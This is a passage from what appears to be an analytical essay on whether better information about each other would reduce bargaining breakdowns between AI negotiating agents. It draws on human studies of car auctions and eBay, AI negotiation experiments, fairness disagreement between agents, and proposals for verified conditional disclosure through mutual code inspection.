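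The scarcity of breakdowns is harder to fix. *TERMS Bench*, a test of 13 agents, found that the leading models reach nearly all the deals they can and differ mainly in how much of the surplus they win. If 2% of negotiations fail, an experiment needs about 2,300 negotiations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had 400 in each group even after combining five models, and Cosentino and colleagues had 100. Erdogan and colleagues got more failures by allowing only a few messages, which made information more likely to matter. But real agents can exchange hundreds of messages at little cost, and GPT-5.1's results in the swapping game suggest that the benefit of starting with full information shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

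## Does the human finding apply to AI negotiators?

The experiments with AI agents produced too few breakdowns to settle whether better information would prevent them. Another way to predict this is to reason from the evidence about people, which takes four premises:

1. Among people, removing private information reduces breakdowns.
2. The cause is an incentive to hold out for better terms, which any self-interested bargainer faces, and not a human trait.
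3. AI negotiators act on that incentive.
4. An AI that models its counterpart better removes the same uncertainty.

If all four are true, AI negotiators that understand each other better should have fewer breakdowns. If any one is false, they may still have few breakdowns, but the evidence about people would not be a reason to expect it.

### The evidence about people, and about sales

The claim that private information causes bargaining breakdowns among people holds only in a narrow form. In Bochet and colleagues' experiment, revealing all values and costs reduced failures to agree on low-surplus items but did not raise the total gains. Roth and Murnighan's players agreed no more often when both could see both prizes. Removing private information seems to help most when the hidden fact determines what a party can accept and there is little surplus to divide. The Mexican forecast also produced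 settlements, but it did so by correcting false hopes, without revealing anything the firms were hiding.

Most of the field evidence comes from strikes and lawsuits, where the parties cannot easily leave. A defendant, for example, cannot choose who sues them. Most tests of AI agents use one-off sales, in which either side can walk away, so sales between people are a closer comparison than strikes or lawsuits.

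Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations over used cars at American wholesale auctions. The seller sets a secret minimum price. If the highest bid is lower, it becomes the first offer in a negotiation between the bidder and the seller. Larsen estimated buyers' values from the auction prices, and put bounds on sellers' values from their responses to the first offer. About 35% of the negotiations failed. In more than half of these failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These breakdowns made up roughly 17% to 24% of all negotiations and lost 12% to 23% of the possible gains.

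Larsen also calculated how much of this loss was unavoidable. Private information would cost only $9 to $59 a car under the best procedure that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows. The actual bargaining lost $223 to $1,123 more per car than that procedure would, depending on the type of seller and the estimate. Larsen concludes that the theorem's limits are not the only cause of the inefficiency.

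Private information may have caused more than $59 of the loss, because haggling may work much less well than the best procedure when dealers have secrets. Dealers who knew each other's limits might have avoided most of the loss. The estimate is better evidence about procedure, because it implies that different rules could prevent most of the loss even if the dealers kept their secrets. The ideal rules assume that everyone knows how values are distributed, though, which real dealers may not. Larsen, Lu and Zhang's *Intermediaries in Bargaining* found that the mediator matters too. In phone negotiations over used cars, high-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low-performing ones. They helped the parties agree faster, rather than pushing them to continue when they disagreed.

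In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) examined more than 25 million eBay listings where a buyer responded to the listed price with an offer. Each side could make up to three offers, and each offer expired after 48 hours. According to the published version of the paper, a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, and most ended in a delayed agreement or none. Backus and colleagues see the frequent failures as consistent with private information and with the cost of bargaining. But an offer does not reveal what the item is worth to either side, so in many of the failed negotiations, there may have been no price that suited both.

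AI agents have done better than the car dealers so far. Larsen's figures imply that the dealers missed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the deals that would have suited both sides, while the models in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment missed 2% to 14%. But the dealers had real money at stake and other cars they could buy.

Negotiators lose less from a breakdown when they can make a deal with someone else. Suppose a car is worth 10,000 to a buyer and 9,000 to the seller, so a sale creates a surplus of 1,000. If another seller offers the same car for 9,200, the buyer will pay the first seller no more than 9,200, and the surplus from that deal is only 200. An AI agent that can easily contact hundreds of sellers will often be in this position. But its contract zones are also narrower, and in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, full information helped most when the zone was narrow.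 The evidence from strikes is probably a better guide to agents that renegotiate a long supply contract, where changing partners is expensive.

### An incentive or a human trait?

In the screening example, the union risks a strike because the higher demand earns it more on average. That calculation doesn't depend on the negotiator being human. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that such failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not solve them. Greater ability could even make them more common, because an agent that works out that the higher demand earns more will cause a strike half the time, while one that misses this and makes the safe demand never will.

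People often do better than theory predicts, as Bochet and colleagues' players did when their values and costs were private. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, suggest that advanced AI agents may follow game theory's predictions more closely than people do. If so, private information could harm AI negotiators more than it harms people, and removing it could help them more.

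Human bargaining also breaks down for reasons unrelated to private information, such as disagreement about what is fair, and AI agents could share some of these reasons. On eBay, people often offer to split the difference between the two sides' latest prices. Backus and colleagues found that the other side accepts these offers more often than some offers that would give it more money.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained agents that fully knew each other's payoffs, so private information about payoffs could not cause a breakdown. In the simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose between options B and S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. An agent trained to maximise the total prefers B, because the two payoffs add up to 5 under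 B and 4 under S, while an agent trained to value equality prefers S.

In this game and a more complicated one, agents trained separately on the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and agents trained on different principles did much worse. In the more complicated game, some agents also mistook the other side's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch principles when they detected this kind of disagreement. These agents failed to coordinate only when the two sides had no acceptable principle in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit, because the player who would get 4 from B gets only 2 if the other insists on S. Each developer therefore has an incentive to build a stubborn agent, even when everyone knows all the payoffs. If both developers do this and their agents hold different principles,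 both get nothing.

Stastny's agents were small systems playing simple games, and they could not discuss their differences. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so agents from different companies may disagree less about fairness than Stastny's did. That writing could also teach them bad habits, such as vengefulness and a tendency to see one side's gain as the other's loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests changing the training data or methods to reduce both.

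An AI negotiator could also adopt its client's optimism. If a plaintiff and a defendant each give their agent an overly hopeful estimate of the case, agents that trust those estimates may go to court, like the two lawyers in the earlier example who had read the same file. This can happen even if the agents themselves are unbiased. In the closest experiment, by Kirshner and colleagues, a supplier's agent bargained from a false cost figure that its own side had given it. Stastny and colleagues leave disagreement over beliefs to future research.

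An agent's bias toward its own side may be easier to correct than its client's. Students disagreed less when they learned their roles only after reading the case. Similarly, a second copy of the model could read the case file without knowing which side it represents. This second reading would help only if the file contained more than the client's account.

### Do AI negotiators hold out for more?

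Current agents do so unevenly. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, agents demanded more when they could see everyone's exact figures, and missed deals as a result. A smaller test gave the exact figures to only one side. In all four models tested, sellers got a smaller share of the gains when only the buyers had the figures and a larger share when only the sellers had them.

In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, by contrast, agents that moved towards what they thought the other side wanted typically gained nothing on their own top priorities or did worse on them. Perhaps agents exploit what they know when they have to name one price, but lose track of their own interests when they negotiate ten terms over many rounds. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different models.

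Training for profit might make agents hold out more. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and co-authors in which a negotiator trained by reinforcement learning reached agreement with people less often than one that imitated human negotiators. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' training also lowered agreement rates, but Bergemann and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised the agreement rate of a seller that had become too choosy. These results are compatible because reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards whatever earns most against its training opponents. A choosy seller can usually earn more by accepting more deals, while one that accepts everything may earn more by holding out.

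On this reasoning, training should make agents behave more like the bargainers in screening models, who risk a breakdown only when they expect to gain from it and have no reason to risk one once they know the other side's limit. The human finding would then apply better to trained agents than to current ones. But the seller in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study knew the buyer's limit and still lost deals after training, so this prediction may not hold.

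Agents might also hold out less against copies of themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an argument that an agent facing a very similar opponent should avoid aggression, because the opponent will probably make the same choice. Erdogan and colleagues' main experiments paired copies of the same model and showed no obvious effect of this kind. GPT-5.1 sellers still took nearly all of the surplus when they could make the only offer. The argument also fits bargaining poorly, because a buyer and a seller built on the same model still have different roles and limits.

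### Guessing the other side's limit

In theory, an agent that is good at guessing the other side's limit should have fewer breakdowns. The earlier seller, with a cost of 35 and a single offer to make, asked for 67.5 and lost half of its possible deals. Suppose it can now estimate each buyer's value to within 5. If it estimates one buyer's value at 60, the true value is between 55 and 65. The seller's best demand is then 55, which any buyer in that range will accept.

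If the seller's cost were 52 instead, its best demand would be 58.5, and the buyer would refuse 35% of the time. The guess is just as accurate, but the seller has less to lose from a refusal, so it takes the risk.

This calculation assumes that the buyer accepts any price below its limit. A buyer that doesn't realise the seller has guessed its limit may refuse 55, hoping to pass for one that can pay only 50. The seller knows the buyer can pay more and waits for it to give in. Roth and Murnighan's players failed to agree most often in a similar position, when only the player with the smaller prize had seen both prizes and the other player did not know this.

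Two AI negotiators may each guess the other's private information correctly and still lack complete information, because neither knows what the other has worked out. Either agent can announce its guess, but a bluffing agent would make the same announcement.

Current models learn something about the other side by talking to it. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, even agents with no information about the other side's priorities identified them better than chance. But guessing from what an opponent says gives that opponent a reason to lie. The GPT-5.1 buyer that overestimated a seller's cost had drawn a sensible conclusion from the seller's false statements. An agent that pays closer attention to its opponent could be easier to mislead.

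### Proof instead of guesswork

Verified disclosure avoids this problem because nobody can fake it. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that being able to prove a fact is often enough for the truth to come out, as in Chun and colleagues' argument about firms' accounts. They also note that disclosure fails if the proof reveals something else that the other side could exploit.

They illustrate this with a model of war, to which we can add numbers. Countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. B would win 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak. Only B knows which it is, and A thinks the two equally likely. A weak B would accept a settlement of 20, but a strong B would need 60. Offering 20 gives A 50 on average, while offering 60 gives it 40. So A offers 20, and a strong B goes to war.

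B could let A's inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that A could attack. If that attack would reduce B's payoff by 15, a strong B gets 60 from war and only 45 from an inspection followed by a settlement of 60, so it keeps the inspectors out. A company has the same problem if the accounts that would prove its costs also identify its best customers.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which B's agent reveals the army's strength only if A's agent has already bound itself to a settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. If a strong B gets 70 under that settlement, A gets 30, compared with 20 from a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind always make an efficient outcome possible in equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by departing from it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out,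 because it concerns parties who can lie about their values. But many worse outcomes are also equilibria of the same game, so the proof does not show that the agents will reach an efficient one.

Software might make such commitments because one program can inspect another. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's design, each agent runs the other's code to check that it will disclose its private information and keep to the deal. Two such programs could check each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without a full check. If that probability is 1%, an agent that cheats can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

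The practical obstacles are large. Each side must prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and that code may contain the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the two agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything the other side refused to disclose. They acknowledge that no current AI system is transparent enough for their scheme, and that agents from different developers may be unable to verify each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing a model's source code may be impractical.

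*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that progress in AI may not prevent bargaining failures, but it also treats conditional disclosure as a promising direction for research. These positions are consistent because the warning is about what will happen by default, while DiGiovanni and Clifton describe what developers would have to build.

Companies may not want their agents to be able to prove anything. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that a party who can disclose hard evidence may end up worse off than if it could not. Suppose a product costs a seller nothing and is worth either 60 or 100 to a buyer, with equal probability. If the buyer can prove nothing, the seller asks for 60, because asking for 100 would earn only 50 on average. A buyer who values the product at 100 therefore gains 40. If buyers can prove their values, the seller may charge 100 to anyone who offers no proof.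 Buyers who value the product at 60 then show their proof and pay 60, while the others pay 100 and gain nothing. The evidence doesn't prevent any breakdowns here, because every buyer would have bought without it.

Disclosure also does not settle how to divide the surplus. Once A knows that B's army is strong, any settlement that gives B between 60 and 80 suits both. If A's developers built its agent to offer no more than 65 and B's developers built theirs to accept no less than 75, the agents can verify every fact about each other and still go to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that developers will therefore need to agree on target outcomes in advance or build agents that are flexible about them.
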